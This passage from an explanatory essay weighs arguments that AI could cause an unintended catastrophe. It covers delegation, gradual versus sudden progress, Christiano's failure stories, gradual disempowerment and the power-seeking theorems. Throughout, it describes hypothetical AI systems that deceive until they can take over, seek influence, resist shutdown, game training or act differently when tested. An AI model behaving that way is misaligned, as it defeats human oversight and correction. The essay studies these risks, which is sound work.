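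Grace herself gave the main reply, which was her best guess that AI systems would easily beat humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so they might be in an even stronger position than the simple story suggests. On her account, one machine somewhat cleverer than a person is not much of a threat, but a large number of cooperating machines might be, particularly if people also give them money, legal rights and positions of authority.

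### Handing over decisions

In the delegation argument, people lose control of the future by handing decisions to AI systems, with no conflict needed to start the process. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes AI systems becoming much better than people at making decisions, or just cheaper or faster, so people hand over most decisions wherever competence matters. People then no longer control the future, so it will probably be bad for them. Christiano wrote in 2014 that people would find it increasingly difficult to directly control what happens once machines did nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines.

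People have already handed part of this work to AI. Amodei says some of the strongest engineers he has ever met now let it do almost all their coding.

Ordinary software already makes many decisions far better than its users could, and it hasn't disempowered them. A navigation app picks the route while the driver picks the destination, and this works because the driver soon finds out whether the app was right. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, describes a harder case, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire someone to run it, with no adult he can already trust. He could use interviews, work trials and references to find out which applicants can seem reasonable, but not which ones will look after his interests in the long run. Someone who lets an AI system design the next AI system could be in much the same position.

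The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection to Christiano's later account of gradual failure. Economists have long studied what happens when people delegate to a doctor or mechanic whose interests differ from their own. As Garfinkel described the exchange to Lempel and colleagues, Hanson argued that nothing in this research suggests that smarter agents are worse ones. Christiano replied, but the debate trailed off after a few short posts. Hanson's point counts against any simple claim that delegating to cleverer agents is more dangerous. But doctors and mechanics are about as clever as the courts, competitors and regulators that keep them honest, so research on them may be a poor guide to agents cleverer than all of these.

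### The comparison with corporations

One difficulty for all of these arguments is that corporations are more capable than any individual and often pursue goals that don't match the public's, yet few people consider them an existential risk. AI Impacts suggests that people avoid being overpowered because they can keep track of which companies are trustworthy and make companies compete for their business. People might be able to do the same with AI systems.

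A LessWrong commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* replied that corporations are safe only because people keep them in check. Multinationals already hire teams of accountants to reduce their taxes, and an organisation with general AI could put vastly more thought into finding loopholes. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a response to Grace, argues that the largest risks should come from the most powerful human organisations, the governments of the United States and China. Both have nuclear arsenals, so comparing AI to governments is much less reassuring than comparing it to corporations.

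Corporations also consist of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and who need a habitable planet like everyone else. Copies of an AI system might not resist in these ways or need a habitable planet, and they could share information much faster than employees. The objection shows that great capability and imperfect goals aren't enough to cause a catastrophe, because existing checks have so far contained organisations that have both. But it gives much less reason to think that the same checks would contain AI.

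### Does danger grow with power?

Aviation is a good test of step 3. Modern airliners are faster than those of the 1930s and carry many more people, but fatal accidents per flight are less than a tenth as common as they were around 1970. Fewer people die in airline crashes in a typical year, even though airlines carry more than ten times as many passengers. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point about bridges. People have strong incentives to keep them up, so they rarely fall down. Garfinkel thought it reasonable to start by expecting people to solve most of AI's safety problems too, although he noted that this doesn't identify a mistake in any particular argument for AI risk.

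The expected harm from a technology each year is roughly *N* × *p* × *H*, where *N* is how often people use it, *p* is the chance that a use ends in a serious failure, and *H* is the average harm when it does. More powerful technology tends to raise *N* and *H*. In aviation, *p* fell by more than enough to offset this, which shows that a technology whose failures could do more harm won't necessarily be more dangerous overall. Aviation doesn't refute step 3, though, because that step concerns only *H*. When two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, 583 people died, far more than any airliner of the 1930s could carry.

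Flying became safer largely because engineers learned from crashes. In 1954, two Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in the air. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they designed pressurised cabins. Learning this way requires that a failure leaves most people alive, that investigators can find the cause, and that the fix still works on the next model.

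AI might not meet these conditions. People can't learn from an accident that kills everyone, so they would have to learn from smaller failures first. Garfinkel expected such failures if progress is gradual, and considered the chance to learn by trial and error one of the main benefits of gradual progress. The cause of a failure could also be harder to find. Metal fatigues in a test rig much as it does in the air, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. And a remedy that works on one system may not work on a more powerful one. Amodei thinks new problems are especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they are doing.

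Aviation and AI also differ in their incentives. Airlines lose customers when their planes crash. AI companies also have commercial reasons to make reliable products, but Amodei expects the race between them to make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of losing control of AI. Regulators can ground one type of aircraft while the others keep flying, but withdrawing a faulty base model could be very disruptive if many products depend on the same few models. These differences are reasons to doubt that AI will become safer as reliably as aviation did, though they don't show that it won't.

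### Why no probability follows

The general accident argument therefore supports the claim that powerful AI could cause a catastrophic accident. To dismiss the risk, someone would have to show that AI systems will stop failing in unintended ways, that people won't give them much power, or that something will reliably keep their failures small, and none of the objections above shows any of these.

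But the argument is compatible with a very wide range of probabilities. If the chance of a catastrophe is *q* every year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰. That is about 0.5% if *q* is one in ten thousand, 5% if it is one in a thousand, and 39% if it is one in a hundred. The four steps give no reason to prefer any of these values over the others.

A reader asked Garfinkel how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, whether by accident or not. His personal estimate was 0.1% to 1%, which he thought was more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern.

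## Does the accident claim depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities?

Many critics of the classic argument first question its assumption that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. If AI improves gradually instead, parts of the argument fail. The accident claim may still hold, because several people have described catastrophes that build up slowly.

### What the jump does

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski traced three conclusions of *Superintelligence* to the assumption that AI capabilities will jump suddenly: one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, people can't solve misalignment by trial and error, and a treacherous turn is likely.

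A head start gives a large lead in power only when progress is fast. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its rivals. If everyone's capabilities double every eighteen months, the leader is only 26% more capable. If they double every two weeks, six months allows thirteen doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable.

Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. If the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of world output. He saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional without rapid changes.

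Other readers brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered large empires with a few hundred men. They had help from local rebels and from diseases they brought by accident, but Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that an AI system could find human allies too. So a system might take over without outproducing everyone else. But it would still need a big advantage, and under gradual progress its rivals would probably have AI systems nearly as good.

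If AI went from harmless to overpowering in one step, people would also lose the chance to practise on moderately dangerous systems and study their failures. Nobody would have caught a weaker system trying to deceive its developers, so a treacherous turn would come as a surprise.

### Bostrom's reasons for expecting one

Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated two ideas that people often discuss together. One is sudden emergence, where human-level AI arrives abruptly. The other is an explosive aftermath, where AI improves abruptly once it has reached that level. Bostrom argued mainly for the explosive aftermath. Grace's guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), gives his model as

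d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort going into improving it ("optimization power"), and *R* is how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance").

Bostrom expected *O* to rise once AI reached human level, because success attracts investment, and to rise faster after what he called the crossover, the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself. He also thought *R* might fall, because researchers might lack only one key insight, a project could buy far more hardware, and a machine that reads quickly could absorb the whole internet. He concluded that going from human level to radical superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he didn't exclude decades or centuries.

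Much depends on how *R* behaves. Suppose a system is past the crossover, so that *O* grows in proportion to *I*. If *R* is constant, growth is exponential. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and *I* grows only linearly. Bostrom also considered a case where *R* falls. If AI had been doubling in capability every 18 months on constant human effort, he reasoned, *R* must have been falling in inverse proportion to *I*. With *O* now rising as well, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², which has the solution

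*I*(*t*) = *I*₀/(1 − *kI*₀*t*).

If growth starts at the old rate, the first doubling takes 13 months, the next six and a half, and the one after that about three. The formula reaches infinity after 26 months, which no real process does, so some limit would have to set in. But the model shows how a process with no literal jump could still become too fast for anyone to follow.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind will happen. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks the 18-month figure doesn't match past evidence, because better hardware has brought less than proportional gains in intelligence. If he is right, *R* was not falling in the way Bostrom supposed, and the formula above doesn't apply.

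Grace had doubts too. To picture the crossover, she imagined Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement comes slightly sooner. A product has to do a lot of its maker's work before this feedback matters. She also asked why a machine that could read quickly wouldn't have read most of the internet on its way to human level. She was right, since developers trained language models on vast amounts of online text while the models were still far below human level at most tasks.

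The Machine Intelligence Research Institute still expects a large gap to open up. *The Problem*, its statement of the case, argues that AI could modify itself far more rapidly and fundamentally than people can, given the speed and memory of computers and the ease of redesigning digital systems. These are good reasons to expect AI to overtake people by a wide margin at some point, but weaker reasons to expect one project to get there long before the others.

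### Garfinkel's case for gradual progress

Garfinkel uses "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky, for the scenario behind many classic presentations of the risk. In this scenario, AI hardly changes the world for years, and then, within a day or perhaps a month, somebody has a system about as clever as a person in most respects. He told Lempel and colleagues that he could find no argument in *Superintelligence* for expecting this rather than "smooth expansion", his term for AI systems doing more tasks each year and gradually becoming more general. Under smooth expansion, by the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already be far better than people at most things, and many other very capable systems would exist.

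Garfinkel argued that progress need not stop being smooth when AI can do science, because "do science" isn't a single task. The staff of a chip maker such as Intel or Nvidia do many different tasks, and machines will probably take these over a few at a time. Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) makes a similar argument from history. Most innovation has come in small steps, spread across many industries and places, and even the largest steps have benefited most of the world.

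Garfinkel thought the evolution of human intelligence was the best place to look for an argument for a sudden jump. Relatively few generations and mutations separate humans who have been to the Moon from ancestors who could make only very crude tools. A similar change in AI might look sudden on a human timescale. But he hadn't seen anyone work out whether AI development resembles evolution in the relevant way.

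He put the probability of a really large jump below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. As a rough measure of "large", he mentioned Christiano's test, a sudden move from the usual economic growth of about 3% a year to 50% or more. He gave at least a one in three chance that the pace of change will eventually become radically faster. If that happened, he thought there was a less than 5% chance that the transition would take two years or less.

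### Would people notice small deceptions first?

Garfinkel also used gradual progress to answer the treacherous turn argument. He argued that before a system deceives people well enough to destroy the world, others should deceive them badly, or about something minor. He pointed to an existing example, in which a simulated robot hand learned during training to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

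Defenders of the treacherous turn reply that a clever system would not lie until it could get away with it. Garfinkel found it hard to believe that this would hold in a world with millions of AI systems in use. Children lie all the time although adults often catch them, and they probably need practice to lie well. Even if each lie has a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that fifty in a row succeed is only about 0.5%.

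That calculation assumes that the lies are independent, but AI systems' lies might not be. If millions of copies of one model all hold back for the same reason, they give no more warning than a single copy would. Still, the reply works only if every system is good at judging when it can get away with deception before any has had much practice, and the deception Amodei describes suggests that real models are not so careful.

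It is harder to predict what people would do about the warnings. In a comment on Adamczewski's work, Rohin Shah wrote that he wasn't satisfied with the idea that people can fix misalignment early on. The fault may be obvious but not easy to fix, and people may keep using the faulty system because it is "aligned enough" to be useful. Shah did expect humanity to cope, but he admitted that this was mostly general faith in people's ability to deal with problems. He also admitted that nobody had a good account of why the failure wouldn't happen or how people would repair it.

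Another commenter described how things might go wrong over decades. AI accidents get steadily worse, but the safe designs are less powerful and people can't resist tinkering with the unsafe ones. Every accident starts a bitter political argument. Some countries ban the research while others speed it up, believing that smarter systems will help solve the problem. The commenter was fairly confident that a 200-year transition would be slow enough to avoid this, and less confident about shorter ones.

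Garfinkel had conceded something similar when he cited climate change as a problem that people saw coming but have not handled well. He still thought it much better to see a problem coming than to be surprised by it, which seems right. Gradual progress makes a warning likely, but the warning helps only if people can find a remedy and are willing to accept its drawbacks before the next, more capable system arrives.

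Jan Kulveit made the same distinction in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). Continuity means that there will be intermediate systems, such as ones that try to deceive people but do it badly. Developers could test for deception throughout training and stop when the results got worse. But he added that "continuity does not imply safety". One reader asked whether a jump differed in practice from a smooth rise from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence over 24 hours. Kulveit thought it did, because a developer with good monitoring could still halt partway. The reader expected even a year or two to be too short, since the remedies would be difficult and competition would rule out a pause. Knowing that progress would be continuous wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is mainly about how people would behave.

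### Christiano's two failures without a jump

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of how AI could go wrong gradually. It tells two stories. The slow one, "going out with a whimper", runs roughly like this:

1. Developers can train AI systems to pursue things that are easy to measure, such as profits, reported crime or how satisfied people say they are.
2. What people really want, such as safe streets or a good life, is much harder to measure.
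3. As AI improves, society gets better at reaching measurable goals much faster than at reaching the others.
4. For a while people notice the gap and choose better measures. Eventually the world becomes too complicated for them to tell what is going wrong, and their own reasoning no longer has much influence on where society is heading.

A police force might lower recorded crime partly by making crimes harder to report. Today, journalists and voters can find this out. In Christiano's story, AI systems pursuing measurable goals of their own also shape what journalists and voters see.

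In the other story, "going out with a bang", the disaster comes from systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps whatever scores well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would score well, because it would get more responsibility by doing good work. Such systems could spread through the economy while behaving helpfully. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack, some systems stop cooperating, and others follow as the situation gets worse. By then, people depend on AI too heavily to switch it off and recover.

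So a sudden catastrophe can follow a gradual build-up. This scenario includes a treacherous turn, but no single system needs a decisive strategic advantage. As Shah put it, the classic argument depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of the next one, whereas this one depends on how far AI systems in general are ahead of people. Gradual progress may close the first gap while the second keeps growing. The gradual versions could also be violent. If armies come to rely mostly on machines, systems that stop obeying people could use force that people can't resist.

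The bang scenario depends on training producing systems that seek influence, which many people dispute. The whimper scenario requires only poor measures and strong optimisation. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that he could cut almost every factor he was about to list and some risk would remain, since each made the situation only a little worse.

### Gradual disempowerment

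Both of Christiano's stories involve AI systems that aim at the wrong thing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even without much misalignment in individual systems. Institutions such as the economy and the state serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. Voting and consumer choice also help, but they work better when voters and consumers are hard to do without.

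AI could remove this need one job at a time, as organisations hand over work to keep up with their competitors. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think, much like some governments that depend on oil money today. The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers can press for laws that suit them, and a culture that AI systems largely produce may make those laws seem normal. Eventually, people might not be able to secure even food or shelter.

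This counts as an accident in the broad sense, since nobody intends the outcome. It also differs from deliberate lock-in, where somebody does.

A fairly strong objection to this argument is that if AI systems do what their users want, people could ask them where this is heading and how to prevent it, and get good advice. They could also tax the new wealth and share it out while they still have the votes. The reply is that good advice doesn't solve a coordination problem. Each company and country might understand the danger and still be unwilling to act first. Climate change again shows that this can happen, but also that people can make some progress.

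### What the economics of delegation adds

Economists call people who delegate "principals" and those who act for them "agents". Hanson objected that cleverer agents aren't known to be worse ones. To illustrate this, he asked readers to picture a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, looking for people to manage the kingdom. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* quotes him as writing that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing more capable agents, and that he suspected the opposite.

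The history of young monarchs is less reassuring. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne. The boy then disappeared. Many other child rulers kept their crowns, so Edward's case doesn't refute a claim about averages. But it suggests that the child's safety depends on whether anyone else can stop a capable regent, not just on how good a regent the child picks.

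Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Economists measure the cost of delegation partly by "agency rents", the extra benefit an agent can extract because the principal can't fully observe or control its work. If those rents are always small, Christiano's stories look less plausible. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the findings don't transfer easily to AI, because economists have studied very different situations. Their models usually assume, for example, that contracts can be enforced and that the agent works for pay. They rarely feature a principal who is much less capable than the agent. So the literature supports Hanson less than he thought, and it doesn't support Christiano either.

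They did think that new models of agency could help, since AI systems might build up wealth and influence through rents. Some of this work now exists. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to groups of AI systems in which one assigns subtasks to the rest. It defines "agency loss" as the gap between what the principal intended and what the whole group does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the law of agency as well as the economics. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret.

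Christiano gave his most direct answer to the worry about Hanson's comparison in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, though he didn't present it as a reply to Hanson. People can reverse a decision to hire one capable agent, but Christiano imagined delegating the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees. Together they would be much more powerful than humanity, people would have no alternative workforce, and nearly everyone who was getting anything done would oppose reversing the change. Even if each act of delegation benefited the person who made it, as Hanson expects, the combined effect could be that people lose control. This leaves open whether the systems would want to resist, but it explains why evidence about ordinary agents can't rule out such a loss of control.

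### Is there only one try?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the classic argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title is its conclusion. Adler, who has worked in AI safety and security for nearly a decade, explains in a review of the same title why Yudkowsky and Soares think controlling a superintelligence is harder than space flight. A team that crashes a spacecraft loses a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars but can try again, whereas if people fail to control a superintelligence, there may be nobody left to try.

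Several reviewers thought this argument relied on a discontinuity that the book hadn't defended. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects their complaints ("foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement). Clara Collier wrote that learning from mistakes is impossible only if today's systems are so unlike superintelligence that present work is irrelevant to it. The philosopher Will MacAskill felt the book skipped the crucial period between current models and strong superintelligence, when, he argued, people could use each generation of AI to help align the next. Scott Alexander thought the book really did envision a single AI going "from zero to scary" too quickly for anyone to notice, and said he didn't understand why.

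Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their argument needs a sudden jump in capabilities. They think the decisive change comes when AI systems become able to take over, however gradually that happens. Suppose that yesterday's model would certainly fail if it tried to take over and that today's model, only slightly more capable, would succeed. A misaligned model has every reason to behave well until it can succeed, and then it has an enormous amount to gain by turning on people. Yesterday's good behaviour is therefore little evidence of how today's model will act.

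They seem right about this, since there could be a threshold even on a smooth curve. But it takes more than that to show that developers will almost certainly fail at the threshold. Christiano separated two claims that he thought Yudkowsky often ran together. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before then. Buck Shlegeris, who researches how to control untrustworthy AI, made the same point in an exchange with defenders of the book. If progress is gradual, he asked, wouldn't people have found the dangerous behaviour in weaker models by looking harder? He complained that the book's defenders kept switching between saying that progress won't be gradual and saying that it wouldn't matter if it were.

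People do sometimes succeed on a first critical try. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded successfully in space, too far away for any crew to repair it, after engineers had spent years testing it on the ground. Such testing may be less reliable for AI, because some models already behave differently when they recognise a test.

One commenter on the collected reviews gave the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The commenter meant this as a case of sudden failure without a sudden cause, since temperature changes smoothly but the seals either held back the hot gas or didn't. It also illustrates Shah's point well, because engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights and NASA kept flying a shuttle that seemed to work well enough.

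### Is AI speeding up AI research?

How gradual progress will be depends a good deal on how far AI can take over the work of improving AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they call for some caution, but such a large rise in six months is unlikely to be entirely a measurement artefact.

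The effect on speed could still be modest for now. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. A steady rise in AI's share of the work could therefore speed up research rather abruptly as that share nears 100%, unless the last few tasks are especially hard to hand over.

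Those tasks may well be hard. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that judgement is lagging behind technical skill.

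So far there is no sign of an explosion in overall capabilities. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and it has since risen by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. Scores on single tests can jump much more suddenly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best score of 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% in September. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people will always be able to find some smooth curve afterwards, and that it won't be the one with the most practical impact. That is hard to refute, but it also means their view makes few predictions that can be checked beforehand. A steady index isn't completely reassuring, because much of the research behind the models of September 2026 took place before Claude was leading a quarter of the work.

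Forecasts of future progress are bolder. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports on a paper by more than 20 researchers, in which some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. MacAskill rejects a sudden leap but still thinks automated AI research could lead to superintelligence in only months or years. Such progress would be gradual in Garfinkel's sense, with systems at every stage in between, but it would leave much less time to learn from them than he had in mind.

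| Conclusion | If there is a jump | If progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| One system gains a decisive strategic advantage | Plausible, because a short head start becomes a huge lead | Much less likely, unless progress is so fast that a few months' lead is enough |
| People can't learn by trial and error | Largely true | Mostly false for weaker systems, but nobody can rehearse the first situation in which AI could really take over |
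| A treacherous turn takes people by surprise | Plausible | Less likely, since clumsier deceptions should come first, but possible if people don't or can't act on them |
| Misaligned systems together displace human control | Possible, but one system may get there first | Survives, and doesn't need a single leader |
| People lose influence although most systems work as intended | Possible, but there may be little time for it | Survives, and depends on competition and institutions |
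| An existential catastrophe is likely | Follows only with the classic argument's other premises | Doesn't follow without a separate argument about how likely people are to respond in time |
| AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended | Survives | Survives |

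## Does it depend on AI systems seeking power whatever their goals?

Gradual progress could still leave AI systems strong enough to overpower people, but they would need a reason to. The classic argument derives that reason from two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which are supposed to apply even if nobody knows what the systems' goals will be. Several critics accept some version of both theses but deny that together they imply a danger.

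### Possible goals and useful means

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A common objection to the paperclip story is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would know better than to fill it with paperclips. Garfinkel criticizes the classic argument, but he told Lempel and colleagues that he disagrees with this objection. He thought a system could, in principle, be extremely effective at something as bizarre as stacking chairs as high as possible.

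But the thesis only concerns what is possible, and we can infer very little from that about what is likely. A few authors have written novels without the letter "e", for example, but almost all novels contain it.

The instrumental convergence thesis, in Bostrom's 2012 version, is that some means would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the obvious example, since a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been destroyed.

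Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the step from "useful" to "likely to pursue". He separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control in an existential catastrophe.

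More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money and influence but don't want to rule the world. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, gives the example of a father who needs some power to look after his children. It doesn't follow that more power would always be better for him.

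So neither thesis is enough to show that AI is dangerous. Orthogonality could be true without anyone building a system with a harmful goal. A system with instrumental reasons to seek power could also care about things that would hold it back, unlike the paperclip maximiser, which is frightening because it cares only about paperclips. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says the argument also needs two other premises. The first is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they release a system, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman system that values power would be a catastrophic risk to people. Tarsney defends only the claim that power is a convergent goal, and thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

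### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with mathematics. The best-known theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose final version appeared in 2021. They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states, like positions in a maze. A reward function *R* gives each state a number. If the agent passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, its total is

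*R*(*s*₀) + *γR*(*s*₁) + *γ*²*R*(*s*₂) + …,

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, says how much the agent values the next step compared with this one. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that makes the total as large as possible. If *V**(*s*) is the largest total the agent can get starting from *s*, then the power of *s* is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction stops the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

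Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average value of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

The main results are about how many reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of three states (off, room A or room B) and cares about its long-run average reward. Any three different rewards, say 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to those states in six ways. "Off" gets the 5 in two of them, so avoiding being switched off is optimal in the other four. With a hundred rooms, avoiding it would be optimal in 100 out of every 101 assignments.

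Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that, after relabelling the states, the possibilities one action opens up include a copy of those another opens up. Under some further conditions, the action with more possibilities is then at least as likely to be optimal for at least half of the reorderings of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, raises that proportion to three-quarters in a toy example. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

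These results rest on the strong assumptions that the agent acts optimally, knows which state it is in, and operates in a finite world with the right symmetries. Even then, the option that leads to more power isn't always the one more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to more power than going north-east (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but have no theorem about when this would disempower anyone.

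### Why "most reward functions" is not "most trained systems"

In these theorems, "most" means most reorderings of a reward function, with every reordering counted equally. Developers don't pick one at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they may find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

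Thorstad uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would be a robber. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reordering his values would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to commit a crime than before. His upbringing and capacity to learn explain why he has his values, and the number of possible reorderings has very little to do with it.

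Trained systems are also rarely optimal, and they may not be pursuing reward at all. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is sympathetic to the power-seeking argument, mentions that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. Developers use reward as a signal to adjust the system during training. The finished system need not be trying to get it, much as a child who practises the piano for sweets may end up loving music or hating it.

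The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and that it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can solve the problem by telling their systems about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and treat them as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but accepting it means abandoning the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. This seems the most damaging of his objections, because it doesn't depend on optimism about training.

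He also objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as aiming to disempower humanity. That is true, but it matters less, because a system that resists being switched off is harder to correct whatever its other goals, and the off switch is the safeguard many people have in mind when they say they aren't worried.

### Ten windows

In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel had made a more general objection to counting goals. He thought many presentations of the risk implicitly relied on the same argument, that most goals would lead a system to do something abhorrent if it pursued them effectively enough, so there is a good chance that people will build a system that does.

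Garfinkel argued that to predict what a technology will be like, one has to look at the process that produces it and ask whether that process favors harmless designs. Counting the possible designs isn't enough. If an aircraft has ten windows and each can be open or shut, only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements has every window shut, but that doesn't make aircraft likely to fly with a window open. Similarly, most possible preferences about how the matter in a room is arranged would require someone to tear up everything in it, since there are far more ways for things to be in pieces than intact. Evolution nevertheless produced people who mostly don't do this.

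A simple formula shows how much depends on the process. If developers are equally likely to start from any design, then

odds of a bad design = (bad designs ÷ good designs) × (chance that a bad one passes ÷ chance that a good one passes).

For the windows, the first factor is 1,023. If an aircraft with an open window is only a millionth as likely to reach passengers as one with every window shut, the odds of a bad design are about one to a thousand. But if inspectors missed open windows so often that a bad aircraft passed half as often as a good one, the odds of a bad design would be more than 500 to one.

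The objection defeats the argument from counting alone, but it doesn't show that AI systems will be harmless. Developers can't see a neural network's goals the way anyone can see an open window. They have to infer them from what the network does or from partial knowledge of its workings. Garfinkel was optimistic partly because he expected gradual progress, which should let people notice problems early. He also believed that small changes to a network's parameters usually make only small differences to its behaviour, so developers can move towards what they want in small steps. A system that uses people as raw material would be a long way from one that does roughly what its owner asked. He added that he wasn't an expert on how reliably systems behave in new situations.

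### Goals and abilities take shape together

In many classic presentations of AI risk, researchers make AI systems more and more intelligent while separately trying to work out which goals to give them. In these accounts, disaster follows if they achieve the intelligence before they work out the goals. Yudkowsky has often asked how to get a superintelligence to put a strawberry on a plate without destroying the world, as if the system would be complete except for its instructions.

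Garfinkel thought this was a poor picture of how people build things. Bending a metal strip so that it cuts off the current at a certain temperature gives a thermostat both its "aim" of a steady temperature and its ability to keep one. Machine-learning systems start out acting more or less at random. As they get feedback, they start to look as though they are trying to do something, and they get better at doing it.

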